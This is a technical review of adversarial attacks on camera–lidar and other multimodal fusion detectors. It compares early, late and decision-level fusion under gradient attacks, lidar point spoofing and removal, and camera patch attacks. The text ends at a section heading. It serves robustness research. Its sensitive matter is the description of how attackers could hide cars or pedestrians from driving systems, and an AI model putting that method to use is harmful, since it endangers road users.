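The attacks used projected gradient descent, a standard white-box method, to make the model place its boxes badly. The method changes the input in small steps, each in the direction that increases the model's error, and trims the total change whenever it exceeds the bound. The camera attack altered pixel colours. The lidar attack shifted points in space, and the software rebuilt the depth maps from them. Each attack covered either the whole input or only the areas inside boxes around cars, giving four comparisons.

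Early fusion was substantially more robust against one of the four attacks, the whole-image attack. The two designs were almost equally robust against the other three. Both were usually more robust than the single-sensor models.

The ties under lidar attack are weak evidence that the designs are equally robust, because these attacks did too little damage to either model to reveal a difference. Wang and colleagues explain that projecting the lidar points into the image and filling the gaps smooths out part of each shift. On KITTI, lidar attacks had almost no effect on the early-fusion model, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it made little use of the lidar.

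Early fusion was therefore clearly more robust only under the less practical kind of camera attack. When the changes were confined to the bounding boxes around cars, a rough approximation of a patch attack, its advantage nearly disappeared.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the usual way to make a network more robust. At each training step, the software computes an attack against the network as it currently stands, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the attacked input. In the notation used earlier, with θ for the weights, training looks for

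θ* = argmin_θ E[max_δ L(f(…, x_i + δ_i·m_i, …; θ), y)]

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender solves the outer minimization. Solving the inner problem properly at every training step is slow, so Wang and colleagues used a faster method that takes a single step from a random starting point.

Adversarial training removed most of the difference between early and late feature fusion, but partly by making early fusion worse. Late feature fusion became more robust to whole-image attacks after training on them. Early fusion became less robust to them, except at attack strengths where every model did badly. Early fusion's mAP on clean Waymo data also fell from 0.361 to 0.200, below the 0.238 of the ordinary lidar-only model. In one example, the late feature-fusion model drew a box far larger than the car in an unaltered image after this training. Wang and colleagues call this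 adversarial overfitting, meaning that the model's predictions have become too conservative for its boxes to be precise. The image-only detector did become more robust to the attacks it trained on, so the problem may be specific to fusion.

Training on lidar attacks worked better. It made early fusion more robust to whole-lidar attacks, and clean mAP fell only to 0.301 for early and 0.295 for late feature fusion. When the training attacks were confined to car boxes, clean mAP was 0.338 and 0.331, respectively. However, the original models were more robust to lidar attacks confined to car boxes than any of the adversarially trained models.

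Training on one sensor's attacks often weakened the model against attacks on the other. Training on whole-image attacks greatly reduced robustness to lidar attacks, generally more so for late feature fusion. Training on lidar attacks had a smaller effect on robustness to image attacks, and late feature fusion trained on lidar attacks inside car boxes lost essentially no robustness to image attacks. A possible reason, based on the linear model in the previous section, is that a network that learns to rely less on the image must take more of the shared information from the lidar, which gives a lidar attacker more influence. This doesn't explain why early fusion also became more vulnerable to attacks through the camera.

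Wang and colleagues also tried training on both sensors at once, an approach that Kim and Ghosh's theory supports. This made early fusion slightly more robust than the original model to whole-image and whole-lidar attacks. Late feature fusion still did worse than the original under image attacks, and both designs did worse under lidar attacks inside car boxes. Joint training almost always worked better when the changes were confined to car boxes than when they covered the whole input, even against attacks on the whole input.

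No one appears to have repeated the early-versus-late comparison on camera and lidar since. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, still cites only Wang and colleagues for the finding that training on one sensor's attacks can weaken the other.

### AVOD and the form of the lidar input

Wang and colleagues also attacked AVOD, the feature-level detector that averages cropped camera and lidar features. It scored 0.744 for car detection on clean KITTI data. Attacks on either sensor greatly degraded its performance, the lidar attack more than the camera attack.

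Lidar attacks did a lot of damage to AVOD but little to YOLOv4. Wang and colleagues suggest that the input format is responsible, because AVOD's top-down map keeps every shift of a lidar point, whereas YOLOv4's depth maps blur part of the shift away. They had to halve the bound on these shifts, from 0.3 to 0.15 metres, when training AVOD on lidar attacks. Training on attacks against one sensor slightly improved robustness to those attacks and reduced robustness to attacks on the other. Joint training made AVOD far more robust to image attacks than training on lidar attacks alone did, while its robustness to lidar attacks changed little.

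AVOD differs from the YOLOv4 models in too many ways for a controlled comparison of fusion points. Still, if the explanation is right, how a system encodes its lidar points can matter more than whether it fuses them with the image early or late.

### The order reverses for sound and video

Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) found in *Audio-Visual Event Recognition through the Lens of Adversary* that later fusion was more robust. Their networks label sounds, such as sirens or barking, in ten-second YouTube clips from AudioSet, a dataset of about two million clips and 527 kinds of sound. The audio network passes a spectrogram, an image-like map of sound frequencies over time, through convolutional layers and then two transformer blocks, which relate distant moments to one another. A separate network, pretrained on other videos, encodes the pictures.

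Li and colleagues fused audio and video at four points. "Early" fusion attaches the video features to the audio spectrogram. Two middle versions attach them later, one before the transformer blocks and one after. "Late" fusion runs complete audio and video models and combines their predictions. They attacked only the audio, using a universal perturbation, which is a single pattern computed on the training set and added to every test clip. The perturbation's total size was the same for each model.

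| Point of fusion | mAP, clean | mAP, audio attacked | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.41 | 0.07 | 17% |
| Before transformer blocks | 0.41 | 0.19 | 46% |
| After transformer blocks | 0.44 | 0.21 | 48% |
| Late | 0.44 | 0.27 | 61% |

An audio-only model's score fell from 0.392 to 0.104 under an attack of the same size, so the early-fusion model scored lower than a model with no video, even though its own video input was intact. The late-fusion model kept well over half its score.

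These labels don't match those in the YOLOv4 experiment. Late fusion here is close to decision-level fusion because each input has its own complete model, although the system outputs a list of sounds and so has no boxes to match. Early fusion here resembles point decoration more than a five-channel image, because a deep network processes the video before its features pass through the audio network alongside the corrupted sound.

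Model size changes along with the point of fusion. Li and colleagues state that the late design has the most parameters and the early design the fewest, but give no counts. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gain comes from keeping the branches separate and how much from the larger model.

The choice of attacked input could also have affected the order. Li, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-scale Audio Visual Learning*, attacked each input separately, but only in a middle-fusion model. On AudioSet, where sound matters most, mAP fell from 0.427 to 0.310 under an audio attack and to 0.339 under a video attack. On Kinetics-Sounds, a smaller set of videos in which the picture matters most, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 85.6% under an audio attack and to 6.6% under a video attack. The same kind of fusion can thus look very robust or very vulnerable,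 depending on which input is attacked. Nobody has reported how the four designs of 2020 would rank under a video attack.

### One altered input against two intact ones

Yang and colleagues attacked one of three inputs to models for kitchen-action recognition, object detection on KITTI and sentiment analysis of film reviews. One of their standard models concatenates the features from each input and passes them to shared final layers. The other averages the outputs of three separately trained single-input models. Averaging is close to decision-level fusion, although for KITTI it happens just before the layer that converts the outputs into bounding boxes.

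The table gives average precision for cars at KITTI's medium difficulty, out of 100. The last column gives the scores of a model trained without the attacked input, which indicates how much useful information remained.

| Attacked input | Concatenation | Averaging | Two intact inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5 | 93.6 | |
| Camera image | 14.3 | 12.6 | 90.4 |
| Lidar depth map | 1.6 | 3.2 | 93.2 |
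| Stereo depth map | 3.6 | 3.1 | 92.8 |

The two intact inputs were enough to find nearly all the cars, but both fused models failed. The attacks were fairly large, up to 16 of 256 intensity steps, whereas Wang and colleagues used 2 steps for adversarial training on images.

Averaging fails because a raw network score has no upper or lower limit. Suppose a positive average means "car" and two intact detectors each give a score of 2. An attacker who pushes the third score to −10 brings the average to −2, and the car is no longer detected. If the detectors output probabilities, the intact ones would give 0.88 each and the attacked one could go no lower than 0. The average would then be 0.59, still above the 0.5 needed for "car". Separate detectors protect against a single corrupted input only if the combining rule limits how much each detector can contribute.

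The kitchen results show that averaging preserved some evidence from the intact branches, which often kept the correct verb high in the ranking after the attacked branch had pushed it out of first place. With the video frames attacked, the correct verb almost never came first in either model (0.1% of clips for concatenation, 0.3% for averaging), but it was among the top five guesses in 58.1% of clips with averaging and 25.0% with concatenation. The two models had been almost equal on clean data.

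Hiding the fusion design from the attacker didn't protect the fused models. Yang and colleagues computed some attacks on a single-input model, without using the fusion network or the other inputs, and applied them to the fused models. Verb accuracy under the video attack was still only 1.3% with concatenation and 2.3% with averaging.

Two smaller tests in the same work compare early and late fusion directly. In the first, the inputs are two to five frames from one video, and the attacker alters one frame. The early model places the frames side by side and processes them as one image, while the late model processes each frame separately and averages the outputs. With two frames, accuracy fell from 69.7% to 16.3% for early fusion and from 72.4% to 46.9% for late fusion. With five frames, it fell from 70.9% to 22.5% for early fusion and from 73.5% to 67.0% for late fusion. Extra intact frames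 made the late model much more robust but did little for the early one. However, frames from one video are more interchangeable than a photograph and a lidar scan, so this test especially favours averaging.

In the other test, models judged whether the speakers in the film reviews had a positive or negative opinion. Under attacks on audio, video and text, a transformer that mixes the inputs from the start scored 15.9%, 18.2% and 27.5% respectively, while the late model scored 56.9%, 51.2% and 39.1%. Both models scored below the 50% expected from guessing when the text was attacked. The late model's scores are almost identical to those of the concatenation model, which suggests that "late" here means late feature fusion.

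### Infrared images and a test on gold prices

*When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (Ma, 2026) tested almost the same pair of designs as Wang and colleagues, but outside driving. Ma turned Shanghai gold prices into two images, a price chart and a grid of technical indicators, and networks used them to predict whether the price would rise or fall the next day. Ma compared early fusion, which stacks the images as two channels, with late feature fusion. Predictions were scored from −1 to 1, where 0 is no better than chance. The attack could change each pixel by at most one intensity step.

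| Small network | Clean | Chart attacked | Indicators attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 0.089 | −0.104 | −0.094 | −0.317 |
| Late feature fusion | 0.121 | −0.029 | 0.084 | −0.072 |

Late feature fusion did better in every column. In a larger network, ResNet-18, it helped against chart attacks but not against indicator attacks, which drove its score from 0.095 to −1.000, meaning every prediction was wrong. This evidence is thin because the clean scores are barely above chance, even after Ma removed days with small price changes. Ma also trained the late models in the table, but not the early model, with an extra term to make their two branches agree.

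Colour and infrared images are closer to the driving problem, but the available tests don't settle which point of fusion is most vulnerable. *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) showed that attacking one sensor could defeat a colour–thermal network that labels each pixel, but it tested only one fusion model. *Quantifying the robustness of deep multispectral segmentation models against natural perturbations* (2023) found no significant difference between early and late fusion of colour and near-infrared images under data poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data rather than with what the sensors record later. The two fused models were the most accurate on clean data and the least robust to the attack.

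Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, compared early, middle and late fusion with a pair of independent detectors, one for colour and one for thermal images. The attack used patterned clothing that disrupted the images from both cameras. With a pattern designed for each target in simulation, it hid the wearer at least 98.8% of the time in every case. These success rates are too similar to rank the designs by vulnerability.

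Tests with real clothing gave lower rates. The wearer went undetected in 73.5% of images with early fusion, 76.5% with middle fusion and 79.2% with late fusion. The independent colour and thermal detectors missed the wearer in 61.2% and 64.4% of images. If a detection by either one counted, the pair would miss a person only when both did, so its miss rate could not exceed 61.2%. But the independent detectors use a different model and also missed fewer people in ordinary clothes (9.4% and 11.6%, against 15% to 20% for the fused detectors), so their advantage may owe little to independence.

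Zhu and colleagues also applied patterns designed for one detector to the others. A pattern designed for their main early-fusion detector hid the wearer from the main late-fusion detector only 11.2% of the time, while the reverse transfer worked 92.8% of the time. But the same early-fusion pattern defeated their other late-fusion detector 96.2% of the time, so these results are not strong evidence for late fusion in general.

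### Possible reasons for the reversal

The experiments that attack one input and compare early with late fusion differ in several ways that could affect the result.

| Experiment | More robust design | What "late" means | Inputs correspond pixel by pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, camera and lidar | Early under whole-image attack, otherwise nearly level | Shared output layer | Yes |
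| Li and colleagues, sound and video (2020) | Late | Two complete models | No |
| Yang and colleagues, video frames | Late | Averaged outputs | No |
| Yang and colleagues, film reviews | Late | Probably a shared output layer | No |
| Ma, gold prices | Late in the small network | Shared fusion head | No |

Different meanings of "late" only partly explain why Wang and colleagues found no advantage for late fusion while the audio-visual study did. Wang's late model shares an output layer, whereas the audio-visual one combines finished predictions. Using complete models may well add some protection, since the audio-visual score under attack rose from 0.21 to 0.27 when fusion moved from the middle to the finished predictions. But both middle-fusion versions had already beaten early fusion by a wide margin. Ma's late models also share a fusion head, and the small one still won.

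Model size alone doesn't explain the reversal either. Wang and colleagues' two-branch detector is also the larger of their pair, because it duplicates the feature extractor, but it was less robust under whole-image attack.

Size could still matter through its effect on training. The two-branch detector had to learn two extractors from scratch on a tenth of Waymo's frames, while the audio-visual models had two million clips and a pretrained video network. Wherever the table has clean scores for both designs, the more accurate design was also the more robust, so each experiment may partly have measured which network had trained better. This is probably not the full explanation, because the last two audio-visual designs were equally accurate on clean data but differed under attack, and in the near-infrared experiment the most accurate models were the least robust.

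Moving the point of fusion can also change which sensor a network depends on. *Impact of architecture on robustness and interpretability of multispectral deep neural networks* (2023) measured this for colour and near-infrared images, using natural corruptions instead of attacks. In image classification, early fusion relied more on colour and late fusion slightly more on near-infrared. When labelling each pixel, both relied more on colour, and late fusion did so more strongly. Networks that relied more on colour were also more sensitive to corrupted colour images. An experiment that attacks only one input could therefore favour either design, depending on the task.

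This fits the audio-visual result well, because the task is to recognise sounds, the attack was on the sound, and the early model sends everything through the audio network. It fits the YOLOv4 result poorly. If early fusion on KITTI made little use of the lidar, an image attack should have hurt it more than it hurt late feature fusion, but Wang and colleagues report no such reversal there.

Yang and colleagues instead credit the separate branches, which keep the attack from affecting the clean inputs' features until fusion. But the lidar branch of the two-branch YOLOv4 was also separate until fusion, and early fusion was still more robust when the whole image was attacked.

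*FusionAudit* (2026) compared 18 published models that combine images and text. The models with the deepest fusion were the least vulnerable to image attacks, and those that merely align image features with the language model were the most vulnerable. But successful attacks were harder to undo in the deeply fused models. Restoring clean values in the early layers corrected 25.6% of the errors in these models, compared with 92.2% in the alignment-only models. This suggests that corrupted data can spread further through a deeply fused model even when attacks on it succeed less often. The models were not trained to differ only in fusion, so other differences may explain the ranking.

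The last column of the table suggests another possibility, that early fusion may resist attack better when its inputs match position by position. In the five-channel YOLOv4 input, colour and depth at the same position describe the same spot on the road. The first layers can compare them directly, and an edge that an attacker paints into the image has no matching edge in the depth map. The other early-fusion inputs lack this correspondence. For example, a row of pixels in Ma's price chart has no counterpart in the indicator grid, so the network has little to compare when the two are stacked. This explanation fits all five experiments, but only one of them has matching inputs, and in that one early fusion did better against just one of four attacks.

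The five-channel detector could be retrained with the depth map deliberately shifted against the image. If early fusion then lost its advantage under whole-image attack, the correspondence between depth map and image would be the likely cause of that advantage. The larger gap is that none of the controlled experiments on camera and lidar has included independent detectors. Adding two complete YOLOv4 detectors with a fixed combining rule, and matching the models in size, would fill it.

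## One lidar spoofing attack on several published detectors

Another way to compare fusion designs is to run the same attack on several unmodified published detectors. A weakness found in all of them is probably general. But the detectors differ in their lidar networks and accuracy as well as in where they combine the data, so a difference in vulnerability between two of them may have nothing to do with fusion.

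Few experiments test one lidar spoofing attack on several published detectors. Most of the 48 studies surveyed by Khan and colleagues attack a single kind of sensor, and only a small number examine fusion. In the largest experiment, Hallyburton and colleagues simulated false lidar points against seven detectors with published weights trained on KITTI. Three use lidar alone. PointPillars groups the points into cells, PointRCNN processes them individually, and PIXOR converts them into a top-down map. Frustum PointNet and Frustum ConvNet use cascaded fusion, and AVOD and EPNet use feature-level fusion.

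### False points that ignore the camera

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) introduced the simpler of the two attacks in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*. It places the sparse lidar pattern of a partly hidden car 5 to 8 metres in front of the victim, regardless of what the camera shows there. Hallyburton and colleagues, who call this attack naive, repeated it with 10 to 200 points. With 60 or more points, it had a consistently high success rate against all three lidar-only detectors.

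Against Frustum PointNet, Frustum ConvNet and AVOD, the same attack generally succeeded less than 5% of the time. The first two are cascades whose lidar networks process only points inside a camera box, so a false cluster in front of empty road never reaches them. AVOD has no such filter and scores candidate boxes all over the scene. But it averages camera and lidar features for each box, and the image patch for the false car shows only road. The intact camera data apparently outweighed the false lidar data, though feature-level fusion does not guarantee this.

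EPNet was the exception. Hallyburton and colleagues attribute this to its high rate of false alarms. Nearly 40% of its detections on unaltered KITTI data were wrong, and it made 2.2 times as many false detections as AVOD. Another possible reason is that EPNet uses a learned weight to attach image features to existing lidar points, so convincing lidar evidence could prevail even where the image shows nothing. AVOD and EPNet responded very differently to the same attack even though they belong to the same fusion category.

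### The camera's range ambiguity

A camera maps a point X metres to the right, Y metres up and Z metres ahead to the image position

u = f·X/Z, v = f·Y/Z

where f is the focal length. Multiplying X, Y and Z by the same number changes neither u nor v. A point on a car 20 metres away and a point 27 metres away on the same line of sight therefore land on the same pixel. The camera box around the car fixes its direction but not its range within the frustum.

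The frustum attack puts the false points inside the frustum of a real car, behind or in front of it. The camera image shows a car in that direction, so it is consistent with the false object, and only the range is wrong. The attacker needs to know roughly where the real car is, but doesn't need to know anything about the detector. Hallyburton and colleagues found that a random cluster of points worked about as well as a pattern copied from a real car.

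In one example, the target was 25 metres away and had 238 genuine lidar points on it. The attack added 20 random points about 7 metres behind it. Frustum PointNet detected a car at the false cluster and none at the true position, although the genuine points outnumbered the false ones by about twelve to one. This is a translation, as defined earlier.

The same ambiguity affects the feature-level detectors, though in a different way. When AVOD tests a candidate box at the false position, it projects that box into the image and crops a patch from the middle of the real car. EPNet looks up the image features at the pixel where each false point lands, and that pixel also belongs to the real car. Point decoration should be similarly vulnerable, because a false point would pick up the class scores of the car in front of it.

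BEV fusion might do better, because it estimates depth from the image. If that estimate were precise, a false object 7 metres too far back would get little support from the camera data. Hallyburton and colleagues tested neither of these last two designs.

### Seventy-five million simulated attacks

To measure how widespread the weakness is, Hallyburton and colleagues simulated attacks on every car that a detector found in the unattacked KITTI validation frames. For each car, they tried many combinations of the number of false points (2 to 200) and their position (from 10 metres in front of the car to 30 metres behind it). They ran about 11 million simulated attacks per detector, more than 75 million in all, and recorded whether the detector reported a false object at the chosen position and whether it missed the real car.

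For every detector except Frustum ConvNet, nearly 100% of cars between 15 and 60 metres away were "attackable" with a false object. Frustum ConvNet's rate dipped between 40 and 60 metres. Hiding the real car was harder. At 35 metres, the attack could hide about half the cars from each detector except EPNet.

EPNet was thus the easiest fusion model to fool with naive false objects, but it was the exception when the attack aimed to hide a car. A detector that reports objects on weak evidence would behave in both ways. The "both" and "either" rules involve the same trade-off.

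The attack rarely worked when the false points were very close to the real car, because the detector merged the two into one box. It worked more often on targets far from the lidar, probably because real cars at that distance return only a few points, so detectors must accept small clusters to find them.

### Why "attackable" cannot rank the designs

A target counts as attackable if at least one of the tried settings fools the detector. With enough settings, almost any detector will approach 100%. Suppose an experimenter tries 100 settings and each works 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one works is

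1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.994

A second detector that fails half the time at each setting would score almost 100%. It is ten times as likely as the first to be fooled at any given setting, yet their scores differ by less than one percentage point. Real settings aren't independent, because moving the false points by a metre often makes no difference, so the score approaches 100% more slowly than in this example. But the sweep covered a very large number of settings, and the scores near 100% for six of the seven detectors suggest that the measure did saturate.

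The measure also relies on hindsight, since a real attacker would have to choose one setting for a particular car without seeing the detector's response. Hallyburton and colleagues believe that a single choice would work across detectors, because the same range of settings succeeded against all of them, but they left a direct test to later work. The sweep therefore shows that both cascaded and feature-level fusion have this weakness, but provides much less evidence of how often an attacker could exploit it in a single attempt.

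### The number of points needed

A second measure from the same sweep does separate the detectors. For each attackable car, Hallyburton and colleagues found the smallest number of false points that worked at any position, then averaged the results. A higher average means the detector is more robust to a weak attacker.

| Detector | Fusion | Form of the lidar input | Points needed |
|---|---|---|---|
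| Frustum PointNet | Cascaded | Points inside a camera box | Most, at intermediate ranges |
| Frustum ConvNet | Cascaded | Points inside a camera box | Middle group |
| AVOD | Feature-level | Top-down map | Middle group |
| PIXOR | None (lidar only) | Top-down map | Middle group |
| EPNet | Feature-level | Individual points | Fewest |
| PointRCNN | None (lidar only) | Individual points | Fewest |
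| PointPillars | None (lidar only) | Points grouped into cells | Fewest |

The detectors' robustness ranking doesn't follow fusion type. The two feature-level detectors fall into different groups, and so do the lidar-only ones. PIXOR, which uses no camera, resisted the attack about as well as AVOD, and EPNet did no better than PointRCNN despite adding a camera. The cascades did at least as well as the rest, but there are only two, and they differ from each other.

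Lidar format matches the detectors' order of vulnerability somewhat better than fusion type does. The two detectors that use a top-down map are in the same group, as are the two that process every point individually. Wang and colleagues suspected the same about AVOD and YOLOv4. Seven detectors are too few to test this idea, because nearly every combination of fusion type and lidar format occurs only once.

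The table is an unreliable ranking of security for two reasons. First, the averages leave out cars for which no setting worked, so the cars on which Frustum ConvNet was most robust, those in its dip between 40 and 60 metres, don't count in its favour. Second, the differences are small compared with the 200 points the attacker is assumed to have. The average minimum was below 20 points for nearly all the detectors at every range.

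### The missing decision-level system

The paper's abstract describes eight perception algorithms as vulnerable to the frustum attack, but the 75 million simulated attacks covered only seven of them. The eighth, Apollo, is the only one with decision-level fusion, and the evidence on it comes from a separate case study of driving behaviour in a simulator. The 75 million attacks therefore don't compare deep fusion with decision-level fusion of independent detectors.

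Geometry gives some idea of what such a comparison might find. Suppose the lidar detector reports a false car at 27 metres, directly behind the real one at 20 metres, and the fusion rule pairs a lidar box with a camera box if their overlap in the image is at least 50%. A car looks smaller in proportion to its distance, so the false car's projected box is 20/27 as wide and as high as the real one. If both boxes have the same centre, their intersection over union is

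(20/27)² = 0.55

and the false car passes. It would fail beyond about 28 metres, or closer than about 14. A rule of this kind limits how far an attacker can move the object, but the limits are wide. If the rule measured only the share of the lidar box that the camera box covers, a false car behind the real one would pass at any distance.

A false car that passes the overlap test may still be rejected. If the lidar detector also finds the real car, there are two lidar boxes for one camera box, and one-to-one matching would probably pair the camera box with the real car's lidar box, because their overlap is close to perfect. The false car would then be unmatched, so a "both" rule would drop it and an "either" rule would keep it. If the false points also make the lidar detector lose the real car, the false box gets the camera match and the car appears to have moved. At 35 metres, the attack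 could cause that loss for about half the targets with each of the three lidar-only detectors. Independent detectors with a strict rule might therefore be harder to fool than a cascade, but not immune.

Hallyburton and colleagues expect LIFE, a defence that compares camera and lidar detections in the image, to miss the frustum attack, because false points in the right direction remain consistent with the image, but they did not test it. They did test CARLO, which rejects a detected object if many lidar pulses seem to pass through it. Few pulses reach the space behind a real car, and at least 92% of the successful attacks on each detector passed this check. ShadowCatcher, which examines the region behind an object that should be empty, caught 42% of the attacks on Frustum PointNet but also rejected 97% of the real objects.

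### Removing points instead of adding them

*You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) includes decision-level fusion in its comparison. The attack removes genuine lidar points from one sector of the sensor's view and leaves the camera untouched. It creates strong false echoes so close to the lidar that the sensor or the driving software discards them as unreliable, and the real returns from those directions are lost as well.

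Cao and colleagues simulated the attack on 100 cars and 100 pedestrians from KITTI, all 6 to 28 metres away and detected with high confidence by Apollo's lidar detector. They widened the empty sector one degree at a time. The three fusion systems were Frustum ConvNet (cascaded), AVOD (feature-level) and the fusion module of Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system (decision-level). Autoware runs separate camera and lidar detectors, projects the lidar object into the image and confirms an obstacle only if both detectors find it and their detections overlap by at least half.

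The table gives the percentage of targets detected at each system's standard threshold.

| Target and width of empty sector | Frustum ConvNet | AVOD | Autoware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, no attack | 72 | 82 | 44 |
| Cars, 3° | 56 | 72 | 23 |
| Cars, 6° | 37 | 43 | 15 |
| Cars, 12° | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Cars, 24° (all points removed) | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Pedestrians, no attack | 73 | 80 | 63 |
| Pedestrians, 1° | 50 | 66 | 56 |
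| Pedestrians, 2° | 34 | 36 | 41 |
| Pedestrians, 4° | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Pedestrians, 8° (all points removed) | 4 | 3 | 0 |

All three systems failed once the attack had removed enough lidar points, even though the camera was intact. For pedestrians, attacking half of the sector needed for complete removal brought every system down to 4%.

The ranking of the three detectors varies across the partial attacks. With a 6-degree sector, Autoware, which uses decision-level fusion, kept the smallest share of its original car detections, at 34%, compared with 51% for Frustum ConvNet and 52% for AVOD. With a 2-degree sector, it kept the largest share of its pedestrian detections, at 65%, compared with 47% for Frustum ConvNet and 45% for AVOD.

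Even these percentages are hard to compare, because the systems had different detection rates before the attack. Autoware found only 44 of the 100 cars. The criteria for a detection also differed. Frustum ConvNet and AVOD's 3D boxes had to match the true ones, with an intersection over union threshold of 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians, whereas Autoware's lidar object only had to overlap its own camera detection.

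The complete removal of points is easier to interpret. Autoware's rate fell to zero because a "both" rule can't report an object when one detector has no data. When Cao and colleagues averaged results over looser and stricter thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9, Frustum ConvNet's rate for cars was still 29% with every point on the car gone, compared with 12% for AVOD and zero for Autoware. The camera box still determines where Frustum ConvNet looks for points, and it seems to have drawn a box from whatever points remained nearby. The result was usually too inaccurate to pass the standard threshold, though a badly placed car might still be more useful to a driving system than none.

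Autoware's rule may also have made the system more fragile than its lidar branch alone. When Cao and colleagues tested that branch by itself, they needed a sector of 23 degrees to remove the whole cluster of points that represents a car. The fused system was down to 3% at 12 degrees. As the cluster shrinks, it covers less of the camera box, so it can fail the overlap test while the lidar branch still has points on the car. Cao and colleagues explain the final drop to zero this way, and the same may be true of the earlier losses. An "either" rule would have kept the camera's detection, though without a lidar range.

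### What newer lidars change

Both groups based their attackers on the VLP-16, a lidar from 2016. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023), Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues examined nine lidars, six of them newer models. Many of the newer models randomise the timing of their laser pulses, and one marks its pulses with a recognisable pattern, known as a fingerprint. Manufacturers introduced these features mainly to stop lidars interfering with one another, but the features also make it hard for an attacker to place a false point at a chosen distance.

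Sato and colleagues measured false points on seven lidars, and only the VLP-16 allowed an attacker to inject a chosen pattern. With better equipment, they injected more than 6,000 points on that sensor, far above the assumed limit of 200 and enough to draw a complete nearby car without exploiting any weakness in the detector. The frustum attack is therefore easier on the older VLP-16 than Hallyburton and colleagues assumed, but in its published form it is apparently not feasible on the newer sensors.

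Sato and colleagues also criticise Hallyburton and colleagues' model of the attacker's errors, which scatters the false points forwards, sideways and upwards. The attacker's errors are in the timing of the false echoes, so they can move a point only along the laser beam. The measured errors were about 10 centimetres within a frame and 35 centimetres from one frame to the next. In tests on lidar-only detectors, attacks generally succeeded less often under the earlier model than with the measured errors, so the frustum results may understate what an attacker could do against a VLP-16.

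Sato and colleagues did not test how random pulse timing would affect an attack on fusion. The timing also moves false points only along the beam, so they stay inside the target car's frustum and the camera image still appears to support them. But the points no longer form a compact cluster. Their scatter had a standard deviation of 1.5 metres on one newer lidar, the Helios, and tens of metres on some others. Whether a fusion detector would accept such scattered points as a car depends mostly on its lidar branch.

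Sato and colleagues tested lidar-only detectors by simulating a false car up to 14 metres ahead. Without random timing, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time against each of five KITTI-trained detectors. With the timing of the newer lidars, the average success rate fell to between 16% and 34%. The training data mattered more than the choice of detector. PointPillars detected the false car 30% of the time on average when trained on KITTI, 10% when trained on Apollo's data and 100% when trained on nuScenes. All seven detectors in the frustum sweep were trained on KITTI, so retraining them on another dataset might well change their ranking.

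Removal attacks are easier to adapt to the new sensors. Cao and colleagues' method needs precise synchronisation with the lidar, and Sato and colleagues could not apply it to any of the newer models. They found an alternative that fires rapid pulses at the sensor and needs no synchronisation. Within the affected sector, it removed 78% of the points on the VLP-16, 80% on the Livox Horizon and 91% on the Intel L515. The Helios lost only 25%, though it lost more in the central part of its view, which matters most for driving. The Hesai XT32, the one sensor with fingerprinting, lost 2%.

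That last advantage may not hold. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026), which proposes a stronger fingerprint, reports that adapted versions of the attack still work against lidars with timing fingerprints. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) likewise describes existing countermeasures as not enough to keep a vehicle from missing pedestrians.

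The figures for Frustum ConvNet, AVOD and Autoware come from clean deletion, so they don't cover the newer attack, which scatters many of the points to random distances along their original beams. A cascade would pass that noise to its lidar networks, and a feature-level detector would mix it with the image features, so neither can be expected to fail exactly as Cao and colleagues measured. You, Xu and Demetriou (2026), in *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack*, simulated both kinds of removal and found that an attacker can hide a car by disturbing only the most important directions within its outline, but they tested only the lidar detectors PointPillars and SECOND.

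## Camera patches against point-decoration, feature-level and bird's-eye-view fusion

A camera attack needs far less equipment than spoofing lidar points, since a printed sheet can be enough. But the camera looks like a poor target, because most fusion detectors gain little accuracy from it. *Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) lists the published accuracy of five camera–lidar models trained with one sensor and with both. With lidar alone, mAP is between 0.576 and 0.692, and adding the camera raises it by only 0.007 to 0.088.

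Cheng and colleagues then measured how much an attacker could reduce accuracy through that camera while the lidar data stayed intact. They used white-box patch attacks to try to hide objects from six fusion models and one camera-only model, but did not attack a decision-level system.

One of the six, PointAugmenting, uses point decoration. It extracts image features with a convolutional network and attaches them to the lidar points. Unlike PointPainting's class scores, these features need not have an upper limit.

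TransFusion, DeepInteraction and UVTR use feature-level fusion. The first two combine the sensors through cross-attention, which uses learned weights to add information from one sensor's features to the other's. UVTR projects image features into a three-dimensional grid shared with the lidar. The last two models, both called BEVFusion, use BEV fusion. BEVFusion-MIT is the model by Liu and colleagues described earlier, and BEVFusion-PKU comes from a different group. BEVFormer, the camera-only model, builds its top-down grid from images.

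### Which pixels can disturb a detector

The attack has two stages. The first finds out where in the image a change does the most harm. Let x be the image, p a set of replacement pixel values, and M a mask with values between 0 and 1. The detector receives

x′ = x·(1 − M) + p·M

An optimiser adjusts p and M to lower the scores of all detected objects while keeping the mask values as small as possible. The values therefore stay high only where changing the pixels helps hide objects, and the finished mask serves as a sensitivity map.

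Cheng and colleagues call a model object-sensitive if the average mask value inside the objects' boxes is more than three times the average elsewhere, and globally sensitive otherwise.

They checked the maps by putting a small patch either on the road or on pedestrians. With DeepInteraction, which is object-sensitive, the road patch had no significant effect, and the pedestrian patch mainly hid the pedestrians it covered. With BEVFusion-PKU, which is globally sensitive, a patch in either place also hid objects around it.

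In the second stage, the attacker uses the map to choose where to put the patch. Against a globally sensitive model, the patch can go on the road, where it may hide any nearby object, including ones that weren't there when the attacker computed the patch. Against an object-sensitive model, the patch has to be on the target.

### How a patch on the road can hide a pedestrian

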